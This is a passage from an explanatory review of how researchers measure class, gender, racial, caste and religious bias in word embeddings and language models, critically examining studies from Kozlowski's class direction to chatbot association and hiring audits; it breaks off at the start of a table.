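Kozlowski and colleagues had no wish to remove stereotypes, since they were studying the culture that produced them. From five thesauri, two of them more than a century old, they collected 42 pairs of words for wealth and poverty, such as "rich" and "poor", "affluence" and "poverty", and "opulent" and "indigent". The class direction c is the average difference:

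c = mean of (vector of the rich word − vector of the poor word) over all pairs

A word's projection onto this direction is its cosine with c.

In an invented example with two-number vectors, "rich" is (0.8, 0.6) and "poor" is (−0.6, 0.8), so their difference is (1.4, −0.2). "Affluence" is (0.6, 0.8) and "poverty" is (−0.8, 0.6), so their difference is (1.4, 0.2). The average of the two differences is c = (1.4, 0). The second entries reflect something other than wealth, perhaps how formal the words are, and averaging many pairs helps cancel such differences. If "opera" is the unit vector (0.28, 0.96), its dot product with c is 0.28 × 1.4 = 0.392. Dividing by the length of c, 1.4, gives a projection of 0.28, on the rich side. A word at (−0.28, 0.96) has a projection of −0.28, on the poor side.

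In the Google News vectors, "golf" and "tennis" fall on the rich side, "boxing" and "camping" fall on the poor side, and "baseball" and "basketball" are close to zero.

If the rich words and the poor words serve as WEAT's two attribute lists and all the vectors have length 1, a word's projection equals its WEAT association score divided by the length of c. Both methods therefore rank words in the same order when they use the same lists. The class direction probably also shares WEAT's sensitivity to word frequency and to the choice of words.

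### The check against survey ratings

Kozlowski and colleagues surveyed 398 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to test whether the projections match what people think. Respondents rated 59 items, including jobs, foods, sports and first names, on scales from 0 to 100. For example, they rated a steak from 0 ("very working class") to 100 ("very upper class"). Other scales covered gender and race. The researchers then correlated each item's average rating with its projection in three sets of vectors.

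| Vectors | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books, 2000–2012 (word2vec) | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Google News (word2vec) | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Common Crawl (GloVe) | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The class projections account for about a third of the variation in the ratings (the squared correlation), compared with about four fifths for the best gender vectors.

The class direction also works better for some kinds of words than for others. Kozlowski and colleagues took every pair of items that respondents had rated significantly differently and checked whether the Google News vectors put the two in the same order. For class, the order matched for 96% of pairs of sports but only 61% of pairs of occupations, compared with 50% for guessing. The low accuracy for occupations is a serious weakness for research on bias, because writers often signal a person's class by naming a job.

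The correlation with the class ratings also depends on the number of word pairs. A direction built from one pair had an average correlation of about 0.2. Adding pairs helped less and less, and results with 10 pairs were not very different from those with 40. The preprint of the study, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans's *The Geometry of Culture* (2018), used eight pairs for class. With those pairs, the correlation for the Common Crawl vectors was 0.40, compared with 0.57 in the published article, but the correlation for Google Books was slightly higher than in the article.

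### Why class is harder to measure than gender

Class has no equivalent of the pronouns that mark gender. Class words such as "rich", "posh" and "squalid" are rarer than "he" and "she" and describe objects and places as well as people. The published list of pairs includes "precious" and "cheap", which apply more to objects than to the people who own them.

Class is also graded, with a middle and no agreed boundaries, so a projection near zero is ambiguous. It could belong to a word such as "engineer", which the preprint places consistently in the middle of the class scale during the twentieth century, or to a word unrelated to class. People also disagree more about class than about gender. The survey ratings had an average standard deviation of 23.1 for race and class, compared with 20.8 for gender. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that the people who wrote the texts may disagree too, or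 may see class differently from the respondents. They also point to measurement error, since "rich" and "poor" may not capture class as well as "man" and "woman" capture gender. The survey asked about working class and upper class, and a working-class plumber can be well paid.

Many class words also express a moral judgement. The list of wealth pairs includes "priceless" and "worthless", and calling a person worthless is an insult whatever their income. A text that criticises someone may therefore move their name towards the poor end of the line without mentioning money.

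The same word can have different class associations in different countries. In the preprint, Kozlowski and colleagues compared American and British books from 1890 to 1910. "Worker" and "farmer" leaned lower class in the British books but not in the American ones, while "tenement" was strongly associated with the lower class in the American books but not in the British ones. "Wilderness" leaned upper class in the American books and somewhat lower class in the British ones. The usual word for Black people at the time was much more strongly associated with the lower class in the American books, so a class direction can also reflect race.

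### A century of American books

For their historical study, Kozlowski and colleagues trained separate vectors for each decade from the 1900s to the 1990s, using five-word sequences from Google's scans of about 6% of all books ever published. Since money is only one part of class, they also built directions for education, social status, employment (owners versus workers) and cultivation (refined manners and taste). They added morality and gender for comparison. The cosine between two directions measures how closely they are associated in the books.

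Most of these relationships changed little in a hundred years. Wealth was close to cultivation and status throughout, but only weakly related to being an owner instead of a worker, although sociologists often treat ownership as central to class. Words for owners also leaned slightly towards the immoral end of the morality direction. Cultivation, morality and education stayed close together. The word lists may explain part of that closeness, since "proper" and "improper" help to define cultivation, and "decent" and "indecent" help to define morality.

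Education was the main exception. It was only weakly associated with wealth in the 1900s, but by the 1990s it was closer to wealth than any other direction was. To test whether cultivation explained the link, Kozlowski and colleagues ran a regression for each decade on the 50,000 most common words. Among equally cultivated words, those that scored higher on education tended to score slightly lower on wealth in the first half of the century, but clearly higher by the 1990s. The emergence of this independent link fits the growing importance of degrees for well-paid jobs.

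Wealth had a weak feminine association in the books, even though men earned and owned more. In the 1900s, the nouns closest to the rich end of the line included "perfume", "jewels" and "gems", which were also strongly feminine. Kozlowski and colleagues cite the economist Thorstein Veblen, who argued in 1899 that rich men displayed their wealth through their wives and daughters. The direction seems to have captured how books portrayed wealth rather than who controlled it.

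In the study's preprint, the link between wealth and femininity was strong in the early decades and had disappeared by the end of the century. The published article instead reports general stability, with education as the notable exception. The longer list of word pairs may explain the difference, which is a reason not to rely on a historical trend from a single list.

The directions stayed fairly stable, but individual words moved along them. Word positions in adjacent decades usually had a correlation above 0.9, but the correlation between the 1900s and the 1990s was only 0.6 to 0.7. Early in the century, the words closest to the owner end of the employment line included "lords", "earl" and "bishop", while later ones included "speculator" and "mogul". Some changes make little sense. "Patient" ended the century as one of the words most strongly associated with workers, and Kozlowski and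 colleagues caution that anyone could invent an explanation for that after the fact.

Poor people rarely published books, so the vectors mostly reflect how a fairly elite group of authors wrote about class. Kozlowski and colleagues limit their conclusions to this "literary public".

### Checking change against the census

A historical trend in word vectors could reflect a change in society, in attitudes or in which books the corpus contains. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, tested gender scores against the US census. For each occupation, they measured the distance from its vector to the average of the female word vectors and to the average of the male word vectors, and used the difference as the gender score. In the Google News vectors, this score explained about half of the variation in women's share of occupations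 (r² = 0.499).

They repeated the test with vectors for each decade from 1910 to 1990. The relationship was weaker, with an r² as low as 0.123, but significant in every decade. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the occupations' average lean towards men shrank as women's share of the jobs grew. A given score also corresponded to roughly the same share of women in each decade. A single formula for the whole period had an r² of 0.236, not far below the 0.298 of a model with a separate adjustment for each decade. This consistency is the best reason to think that a change in the score reflects a real change in the workforce.

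In every decade, however, occupations with equal numbers of men and women lay closer to the male words, so the scores did not simply copy the census. The method worked less well for ethnicity. Scores based on surnames explained 28% of the variation in Hispanic people's share of occupations but only 6.5% for Asian people. Garg and colleagues could not test the method for Black Americans, because Black and white Americans share too many surnames.

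The historical evidence for the class direction is less direct, because it comes from a survey that had no scale from rich to poor. Kozlowski and colleagues compared word vectors from the 1950s with this survey from the same decade, in which 30 college students had rated hundreds of words on 20 scales, including "good" to "bad" and "strong" to "weak". The projections correlated with the ratings on every scale, with correlations above 0.60 on six of them.

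### Poverty associations in four language models

Class received little attention in tests of language models until two studies appeared in 2024; audits of hiring choices followed in 2026. Arzaghi, Carichon and Farnadi (2024), in *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models*, measured how strongly four models associated different groups with poverty. With the help of ChatGPT they wrote 50 sentences with two gaps, one for a group and one for a financial word, such as "In the property market, these people are often seen as ___". Rewording expanded the 50 sentences to 843, and inserting the names of groups produced nearly a million. For each one, the researchers compared the probabilities of nine words for poverty and nine for wealth:

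poverty score = P(poor words) / [P(poor words) + P(rich words)]

A score of 0.5 means the two sets of words are equally probable. But in three of the four models, even neutral terms such as "people" scored about 0.60, so the neutral score is a better baseline than 0.5.

| Model | Neutral | Female terms | Male terms | Lowest race term | Highest race term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 0.596 | 0.677 | 0.527 | White, 0.234 | Indigenous, 0.825 |
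| Llama 2 7B | 0.602 | 0.672 | 0.528 | White, 0.270 | Latino, 0.861 |
| GPT-2 | 0.598 | 0.584 | 0.550 | White, 0.592 | Mixed-race, 0.674 |
| BERT | 0.457 | 0.462 | 0.464 | Latino, 0.451 | Indigenous, 0.463 |

Falcon and Llama 2, the newer and larger models, had by far the biggest gaps in scores. BERT, a 2018 model, had almost none, but that may only mean that it made little use of the group's name. It was more likely than the others to fill the blank with an irrelevant word.

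Arzaghi and colleagues conclude that combining disadvantaged groups amplifies the association with poverty, but the effect often appears small in their Falcon results. "Indigenous woman" scored 0.826, about the same as "Indigenous" alone, and "widowed Indigenous woman" scored 0.867. First names had a weaker effect than explicit labels. In Falcon, the gap between white men and non-white women was 0.34 with labels and 0.09 with names.

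The wording of the sentences makes the scores harder to interpret. If a sentence says how a group is "often seen", a model that has learned which stereotypes exist will complete it with the stereotype, as a sociologist might. A high score on such a sentence shows that the model has learned the association, but not that it would treat an Indigenous applicant as a worse loan risk.

### The Silver Spoon dilemmas

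In *Born With a Silver Spoon?*, Singh, Keshari and colleagues (2024) asked models for moral judgements instead. In each scenario in their dataset, SilverSpoon, a person in poverty does something questionable, such as sheltering in a bookshop during a winter storm or stealing supplements for a malnourished child. Someone else catches them and usually calls the authorities, and the model must say which of the two is in the wrong. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 of these scenarios, and the researchers made another 2,000 by substituting synonyms.

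Four people judged the original 1,000. Two came from well-off families and earned more than $200,000 a year, and two came from poor families and earned less than $40,000. The annotators within each pair mostly agreed, but agreement between the pairs was only slightly better than chance. Surprisingly, the richer pair sided with the poor person more often, in 46.67% of cases compared with 36.30% for the poorer pair. Two people per group are too few to show how rich and poor people would answer in general.

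Of the seven models, GPT-4 sided with the poor person least often, in 157 of 3,000 cases. Yi-6B, the smallest model, did so in 1,883. Singh and colleagues conclude that most of the models lack empathy for the poor and that Alpaca agrees more with the upper class.

Alpaca's agreement with both pairs was close to chance, so the claim about it has little support. The raw agreement figures are also hard to interpret. GPT-4 matched 64.7% of the poorer annotators' answers and 57.5% of the richer annotators' answers, but a program that always blamed the poor person would do almost as well, matching 63.7% and 53.3%.

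The larger problem is that everyone who breaks a rule in SilverSpoon is poor, so a model that condemns all theft gets the same result as one that is harsh only towards poor people. Singh and colleagues could have distinguished these models with counterfactual prompts in which a wealthy person takes the same supplements from the same pharmacy.

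## Embedding tests applied to sentences, job advertisements and generated text

WEAT and the class direction both need a single vector for each word, which contextual embeddings don't provide. To run an association test on a contextual model, a researcher has to choose sentences that contain the words, and the choice affects the score. Researchers have also extended these tests to whole documents, including job advertisements and text written by language models. A high score for a document is harder to interpret, because it may come from the text or from the model that turns the text into vectors.

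### From words to sentences

May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, put each test word into a short sentence with little other meaning, such as "This is Amy" or "This is John", so that any difference between two sentences should come from the inserted word. They used a sentence encoder to turn each whole sentence into one vector, then applied the WEAT formula to the vectors. They called this the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT).

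SEAT detected some associations in one encoder but not in another, and its results could depend on whether first names or group labels represented the groups. May and colleagues suspected that the test's assumptions don't hold for sentence encoders in general. They also warned that SEAT can detect bias but can't show that an encoder is free of it.

Part of the difficulty may be that template sentences share most of their words, so their vectors can all lie close together. Suppose "This is Amy" has a cosine of 0.93 with family sentences and 0.92 with career sentences, and "This is John" has the reverse. As with single words, the effect size could still be close to its maximum of 2, even though the cosines differ by only 0.01.

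Guo and Caliskan (2021) replaced the templates with real sentences in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) collects many Reddit comments containing each test word. The program picks one comment per word at random, takes the word's vector in that comment and computes a WEAT effect size. It repeats this 10,000 times and combines the results with a random-effects model, a method from medical meta-analysis:

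combined effect size = sum of (vᵢ × dᵢ) / sum of vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 / (variance of dᵢ + variance between samples)

Here dᵢ is the effect size from sample i and vᵢ is its weight. If the variance between samples is 0.16, a sample with a variance of 0.04 gets a weight of 1/0.20 = 5, and one with a variance of 0.09 gets 1/0.25 = 4. Without the variance between samples, the weights would be 25 and about 11, so a few precise samples could dominate the average even though bias differs between contexts.

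Guo and Caliskan found evidence of every bias they tested, but the effect size for a given bias varied considerably depending on the sentences used. That variation helps explain why a test built on a few templates is unstable. However, all 10,000 samples reuse the same short word lists, so CEAT still depends on the choice of words, as WEAT does.

### Two ways to test generated text

SEAT and CEAT test the model that produces the vectors. To test a language model's output, a researcher can train new static vectors on that output and run WEAT on them. The vectors reflect only the associations in that text. This requires a lot of text, and rare words and random starting values still cause problems.

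The quicker method is to pass the output through an existing embedding model, which can score even a single letter or story. But the score mixes the bias of the output with the bias the embedding model learned from other text. If the embedding model places "supportive" near "she", a letter that calls someone supportive gets a more feminine score, even if the language model uses the word equally often for men and women.

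Swapping the names and pronouns in finished text can help show how much of a gap in embedding scores comes from those words and how much from the rest of the text. In an invented example, a language model writes reference letters for John and for Mary, and an embedding model gives each letter a gender score, with positive numbers for male. John's letters average 0.06 and Mary's average −0.04, a gap of 0.10. When a researcher changes only the names and pronouns in John's letters to Mary's, their average falls to −0.01. Names and pronouns account for 0.07 of the gap. The remaining 0.03 comes from other differences in what the language model wrote, although it still depends on which words the embedding model scores as feminine.

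Generated letters can also be compared with letters written by people. If the same embedding model scores both sets, its own associations affect both scores, so the difference between the scores is better evidence about the language model than either score alone.

*The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) used existing data in which people, as a baseline, and three language models gave their first associations for more than 10,000 cue words. Twelve embedding models then scored the answers along a gender direction. The table shows the correlation between how concrete a cue was and how feminine the answers were, with the sign reversed, so a negative number means that abstract cues drew more masculine answers.

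| Source of answers | Scored by OpenAI's embedding model | Average over 12 embedding models |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| Llama 3 | −0.35 | −0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| Mistral | −0.22 | −0.14 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku shows a stronger pattern than people do when measured with OpenAI's embeddings alone, but the same pattern as people when the results are averaged over all twelve embedding models. With ConceptNet Numberbatch embeddings, the correlations for all three language models were slightly positive, so the choice of embedding model can even reverse the result.

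The human baseline matters because the embedding models themselves place abstract words closer to male ones. Across about 100,000 words and phrases, the average correlation between concreteness and male association was −0.17. Abstract cues probably draw abstract answers, so even a respondent with no gender stereotypes might get a negative score. Guilbeault and Desikan interpret the results as evidence that people and language models have both internalised the bias. The figures more firmly support the narrower conclusion that the language models' answers resemble people's when the same embedding models score both.

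### Job advertisements and simulated recruiters

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026), from the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, combines WEAT with a behavioural test of whether the wording of a job posting changes how language models match candidates to jobs. Earlier research on people had found that "agentic" words about dominance and achievement, such as "competitive", are more common in advertisements for male-dominated jobs and make women less likely to feel they would belong. "Communal" words, such as "supportive", concern relationships and cooperation.

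The researchers created 20 agentic and 20 communal job postings. Gemini 3 Flash drafted each one from a prompt that specified the vocabulary, and one of the researchers edited the draft and checked it against published lists of agentic and communal words. The job titles also differed, with "Regional Director" among the agentic postings and "Patient Care Coordinator" among the communal ones.

The WEAT used the postings as targets and Caliskan and colleagues' eight male and eight female words as attributes. Two embedding models, from the Gemma and Qwen3 families, turned each title and each full description into a vector. In all four tests, agentic postings were more strongly associated with male words than communal postings were, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45. All four were significant in a permutation test with 2,000 reshuffles of the postings.

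These scores are weak evidence about bias in the language models that the researchers audited, because those models neither wrote the postings nor produced the vectors. Kitahara and Yamaguchi themselves call the WEAT results indirect evidence. The postings also contain words chosen because psychologists had already linked them to gender, so a large effect mainly confirms that the two embedding models learned the same link.

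The effect size also does not show that communal postings lie closer to female words than to male ones, although the researchers state that this follows "by construction". Wolfe and colleagues' reanalysis of the original WEAT showed that two groups can differ greatly even when both are closer to the same set of words.

In the behavioural test, six small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) each played a recruiter and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a posting to a candidate. The prompt gave the candidate's gender or race and otherwise said only that they were looking for new opportunities. For race, the researchers wrote 20 pairs of postings with identical titles. One posting in each pair welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" that research on elite hiring has linked to exclusion. The table gives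 average ratings across the six models, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Candidate | Agentic or exclusionary wording | Communal or inclusive wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.72 | 7.53 | 0.82 |
| Man | 6.85 | 7.11 | 0.26 |
| White | 6.16 | 7.16 | 1.00 |
| Black | 6.25 | 8.45 | 2.20 |
| Asian American | 6.69 | 8.26 | 1.57 |
| Hispanic American | 6.41 | 8.38 | 1.97 |

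The change was significant for women but not for men, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe as a penalty that agentic language imposes on women. However, women and men received almost the same ratings for agentic jobs. The larger gap was in communal jobs, which the models recommended more strongly to women. "Penalty" is therefore misleading, though the pattern still looks like a stereotype because it steers women towards caring and cooperative work.

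The race results have a similar problem. Exclusionary wording lowered the ratings of Black candidates most, but only because their ratings started much higher. White candidates had the lowest average rating under both wordings. Mistral was an exception, rating non-white candidates 1.27 points below white ones when the wording was exclusionary.

A clearer racial difference appeared when the models played job seekers and rated their interest in job postings. Exclusionary wording reduced the average interest of Black personas from 8.48 to 6.88 and that of white personas from 8.11 to 7.42. The interest of personas with no stated race fell from 8.18 to 7.45, about as much as for white personas, so the models seem to treat an unlabelled job seeker much like a white one. In the gender version of this task, female personas' interest hardly differed between agentic and communal postings.

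The researchers also gave the models acting as recruiters either the title or the description alone. The difference for women remained with the description (0.69 points) but was not significant with the title. Yet titles had the stronger gender association in the Gemma embeddings, with a WEAT effect size of 1.42, compared with 1.01 for descriptions. This is a reason to doubt that association scores predict decisions.

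### Persona stories in English and Hindi

*Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (Kumar, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) also studies text that differs from the text in the WEAT. Six language models generated 23,400 short first-person texts, such as a nurse's care report or a taxi driver's log. The prompts varied the language, the worker's gender, the occupation (one of 50 common in India) and the personality (for example, highly manipulative or very forgiving).

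The study reports WEAT-style effect sizes of 0.94 for English and 0.93 for Hindi. The researchers calculated these by embedding lists of gendered words, some placed in templates such as "This is ___", with IndicSBERT, an encoder for Indian languages. The effect sizes show that IndicSBERT associates certain words with men or women, which is a useful check on the encoder. They are no evidence about the stories written by the six language models, because the calculation didn't use any of them.

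For the stories themselves, Kumar and colleagues averaged about 1,000 template sentences containing male-stereotyped words into one vector, c(male), and did the same for female-stereotyped words. Each sentence s in a story then gets a score:

bias(s) = cos(s, c(male)) − cos(s, c(female))

A story's score is the score of its most extreme sentence in either direction. Averaging the scores of all the sentences instead gave the same direction for 87.2% of stories.

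Prompts with manipulative or psychopathic personality traits moved the scores towards the male side, and prompts with agreeableness or honesty moved them in the same direction by similar amounts. The researchers emphasise the first result, but the shift was not specific to antisocial traits.

The comparison between languages is weaker still, because a difference could come from the word lists. Hindi stories usually leaned more male than English ones. For GPT-5 nano without a personality prompt, 77% of Hindi stories and 57% of English stories leaned male. But Hindi verbs often change form with the gender of the subject, and the Hindi lists include these forms, with *gaya* ("went") on the male list and *gai* on the female list. A story by a male narrator can therefore move towards the male vector through grammar alone. The published lists also contain different nouns, such as "duke" and "wizard"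 on the English male list and "algebra" and "hammer" on the Hindi one.

Kumar and colleagues tried LaBSE, a widely used multilingual encoder, but chose IndicSBERT partly because it gave "clearer and more stable bias patterns". Choosing an encoder for this reason makes a strong pattern more likely. Reporting results from both encoders would have shown how much the findings depend on the choice.

Three human annotators chose the more stereotyped story in each of 100 pairs, in which one story was written with a personality prompt and the other without. The majority chose the story with the personality prompt in 66% of English pairs and 72% of Hindi pairs. This supports the claim that personality prompts increase stereotyping. It doesn't establish that the embedding score measures stereotyping, because the reported percentages don't measure whether the annotators' choices agreed with the scores.

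### Caste and religion in synthetic Hindi text

In *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of a biased encoder by training new vectors. The team, at the Indian AI company Krutrim, used language models to produce 540 billion tokens of training text in ten Indian languages, much of it based on web pages. To check the Hindi portion for bias, they took a million samples in each of seven styles, trained static vectors on them with FastText, and ran WEAT for gender, caste, religion, skin colour and region.

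Most of the effect sizes were large. Career words were closer than family words to male terms in every style, with effect sizes from 0.92 in how-to articles to 1.58 in stories. Words related to Islam were more strongly associated with negative terms than words related to Hinduism were, and the effect size reached 1.73 in how-to articles. The effect sizes for caste ranged from 0.56 in how-to articles to 1.09 in texts written from the point of view of an invented person.

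The caste test compares names associated with marginalised castes, such as "Paswan", to upper-caste surnames, such as "Sharma". But its list of unpleasant words includes "untouchable", "low-caste" and "backward caste", and its pleasant list includes "Kshatriya", the name of a high-ranking caste group. Text that merely states which castes are marginalised would get a high score. The skin-colour test has a similar flaw, because its words for fair skin include "beautiful".

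Manoj and colleagues also published scores for individual words, which can be used to estimate the effect of the caste terms. In one sample of generated text, unpleasant words were on average about 0.05 closer than pleasant words to the marginalised-caste names, relative to the upper-caste names. Leaving out the three caste terms in each list ("upper class" and "pandit" are the others on the pleasant side) reduces this difference to about 0.02. In the web pages on which the text was based, it falls from 0.08 to 0.05. The web pages thus appear to link marginalised castes with ordinary insults such as "beggar", and the generated text appears to do so less.

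The full tests also show lower bias in the generated text than in its sources. The effect size fell from 1.11 to 0.71 for caste, from 1.43 to 1.14 for religion and from 1.46 to 1.29 for skin colour. This comparison is more informative than the scores for the generated text alone because it uses the same word lists for both sets of text. However, differences in how often the names occur, or random variation between training runs, could also explain the lower scores.

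In a small experiment, the team tried to reduce religious bias in textbook-style Hindi. They replaced about 20 stereotyped passages for each target word with passages that reversed the association, then retrained the vectors. The effect size fell from 1.34 to 1.29, and the team concluded that the method could work at scale. But their other two measurements of religious bias in generated textbook-style Hindi were 1.30 and 1.14. The fall of 0.05 is smaller than the difference between those two measurements, so it is weak evidence that the replacements worked.

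## Whether association scores predict a model's decisions

If association scores predicted decisions, a developer could check a model's word associations and skip the slower work of testing it on hiring or admissions decisions. Researchers have found strong correlations between the two in some experiments and none in others. The results depend heavily on how closely the association test matches the decision, and probably also on how much relevant information the prompt supplies.

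### Early tests on static embeddings

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested debiasing researchers' long-held assumption that removing bias from embeddings also makes the software built on them fairer. They raised and lowered the bias in static embeddings and measured the effect on software for coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to) and for hate speech detection.

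The researchers changed the bias in the embeddings in two ways. Before training, they removed some sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", to reduce bias, or some that contradicted one to increase it. After training, they used an algorithm called Attract-Repel to move chosen vectors. Moving "she" closer to "analyst" and away from "housekeeper" reduces bias, and the reverse increases it. For each version, they computed WEAT effect sizes, trained the software on the embeddings and correlated the effect sizes with the bias in the software's decisions. The experiments covered English and Spanish, using word2vec and fastText embeddings.

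The coreference test used WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun either fits or contradicts the stereotype of an occupation. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", the pronoun refers to the farmer. Software that gets the sentence right with "he" but wrong with "she" is relying on the stereotype. The bias score is the gap in performance between the two kinds of sentence or, for hate speech, between tweets that target different groups.

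No correlation held across all conditions. For coreference, WEAT scores had a moderate positive correlation with the software's bias when the embeddings came from word2vec, but none when they came from fastText. There was no overall relationship for English hate speech. Spanish showed none either, and a few conditions gave negative correlations. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised developers to test applications directly, though they still considered WEAT useful for studying text written by people.

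The word lists may explain much of this result. A WEAT about mathematics and the arts has little to do with whether software treats farmers as men. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings and took the WEAT words from the data used to test the software. The table shows the range of correlations between WEAT and each kind of software bias.

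| WEAT word lists | Coreference, gender | Hate speech, gender | Hate speech, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from the task | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.23 to 0.24 |
| Standard lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

Matching the words made a large difference for coreference but little for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference software has to link a pronoun to an occupation, which is close to what WEAT measures, whereas a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

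The correlations near 0.9 come from favourable conditions, because the researchers also used expanded versions of the matched lists to change the embeddings. They strengthened or weakened the link between "physician" and "he", and both scores changed. These correlations don't show that WEAT could rank ordinary embeddings trained on different corpora. A WEAT score of zero doesn't guarantee fair software either, since at that score the coreference software still performed better on stereotyped sentences, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

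### Disagreement among association measures

Contextual models gave researchers many more ways to measure an association, and the results often disagreed. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) surveyed and compared the measures available for BERT and similar models. Some measures use probabilities. BERT, for example, assigns a probability of 0.615 to "He" as the missing word in "___ is a doctor". The log probability bias score adjusts for "he" usually being more probable than "she" in any sentence. Other measures, such as SEAT, compare vectors, but researchers have differed over whether to use the vector for the whole sentence, the vector for the test word alone or one from an early layer of the model.

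Delobelle and colleagues found that many bias measures were incompatible with one another and depended heavily on the sentence templates, the word lists and the choice of vector. They recommended testing models on actual tasks and avoiding embedding-based measures. However, audits of model output can also disagree with one another.

Later studies of the same generation of models also found that bias scores can fail to predict behaviour. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated an experiment that had reported a strong correlation between an internal measure of gender bias and behaviour, using the same dataset for both. When the internal measure was taken on a different dataset, the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025). In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (2023), RoBERTa-base was among the most biased models on the log probability bias score but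 was the fairest in one comparison of performance across genders.

These findings are now mostly of historical interest because they concern models that developers had to train separately for each task. A chatbot can give both the association and the decision in reply to a prompt, so researchers can match the two more closely.

### Word associations and choices in chatbots

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces two tests for chatbots that appear unbiased on standard benchmarks. On one such benchmark, GPT-4 correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of the questions that lacked the information needed for an answer.

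Their LLM Word Association Test gives a model two names or group labels and a shuffled list of words. The prompt asks the model to write one of the two labels after each word. It might offer "Julia" and "Ben", for example, with words such as "wedding" and "office". If Xa and Xb are the words stereotypically linked to groups a and b, the score is:

bias = N(a, Xa) / [N(a, Xa) + N(a, Xb)] + N(b, Xb) / [N(b, Xa) + N(b, Xb)] − 1

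Here N(a, Xa) is the number of words from Xa that the model paired with a. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one reply, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five arts and humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" with five sciences and two humanities subjects. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another reply it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", for a score of 1.

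The paper's worked example doesn't follow the formula. Julia gets three of the seven wedding words, Ben gets six of the seven office words, and the published score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. That calculation divides by the length of each word list, but the formula divides by the number of words each name received, which gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35.

In the LLM Relative Decision Test, the model invents short profiles of two people and assigns each a role. In one prompt, Julia and Ben are a married couple, and the model chooses who will lead a workshop on weddings and who will lead one on management. In another, a Black preschooler and a white preschooler enter a drawing competition, and the model chooses who should draw "painful" and who should draw "joyful". A decision scores 1 if it follows the stereotype against the marginalised group and 0 if it reverses it, so an unbiased model would average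 0.5.

Bai and colleagues ran the tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. They used 33,600 different prompts covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Association scores and decisions each showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes. Association scores showed none against Asian or Hispanic names, and decisions showed none concerning Buddhism or body weight.

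With so many prompts, the size of the bias matters more than its statistical significance. Dividing each published t statistic by the square root of the number of responses gives an effect size of about 0.42 for associations (76.39/√33,600) and 0.22 for decisions (36.25/√26,529). An effect size of 0.22 implies that roughly 61% of the decisions followed the stereotype, compared with the 50% expected without bias. The models refused about a fifth of the decision prompts but none of the association prompts.

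To test whether associations predicted decisions, the researchers had GPT-4 complete both tasks in a single prompt. A logistic regression, which models the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, gave a coefficient of 0.986, so each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by e^0.986, or 2.68. This is an increase in odds, not probability, although the paper calls it an increase in the "chance" of discrimination. If the odds were even at a score of 0, the probability of a biased decision would be 73% at a score of 1, the strongest association, and 27% of decisions would still go the other way.

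The combined prompt may overstate the link, because GPT-4 chose who would lead the wedding workshop just after writing a list that paired Julia with weddings, and a language model's earlier words affect its later ones. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that the decisions closely resemble the association test, which makes them less like real decisions. The link looks weaker across models, since larger models tended to have stronger associations but decision bias seemed unrelated to size.

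The researchers also compared the prompt-based scores with embedding scores. They had no access to GPT-4's internal vectors, so they used two OpenAI embedding models instead. The correlation was 0.36 across individual prompts and 0.72 after averaging the prompts for each stereotype. The prompt-based scores predicted decisions better than the embedding scores did.

GPT-4 was less biased when it wrote one profile and answered yes or no about that person alone. It approved of women studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time.

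### Chilean surnames and scored applications

In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight newer models to score one person at a time. "Leakage" means that a surname changes the score of an otherwise identical application. The surnames are Chilean because research in Santiago has found that some surnames cluster in wealthy neighbourhoods. The study used ten elite, ten common and ten rare surnames. The rare surnames serve as a control because elite surnames also tend to be unusual.

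To measure association, the researcher gave the models only a surname and asked them to distribute 100 points of probability across levels of university prestige or types of secondary school. To test decisions, the researcher generated 192 profiles of applicants for academic places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and a fixed rule used that evidence to calculate a correct score. The models scored the same profiles with an elite surname, a common surname or no name. The table shows the difference between elite and common surnames on each test.

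| Model | Association (points) | Decision (standard deviations) |
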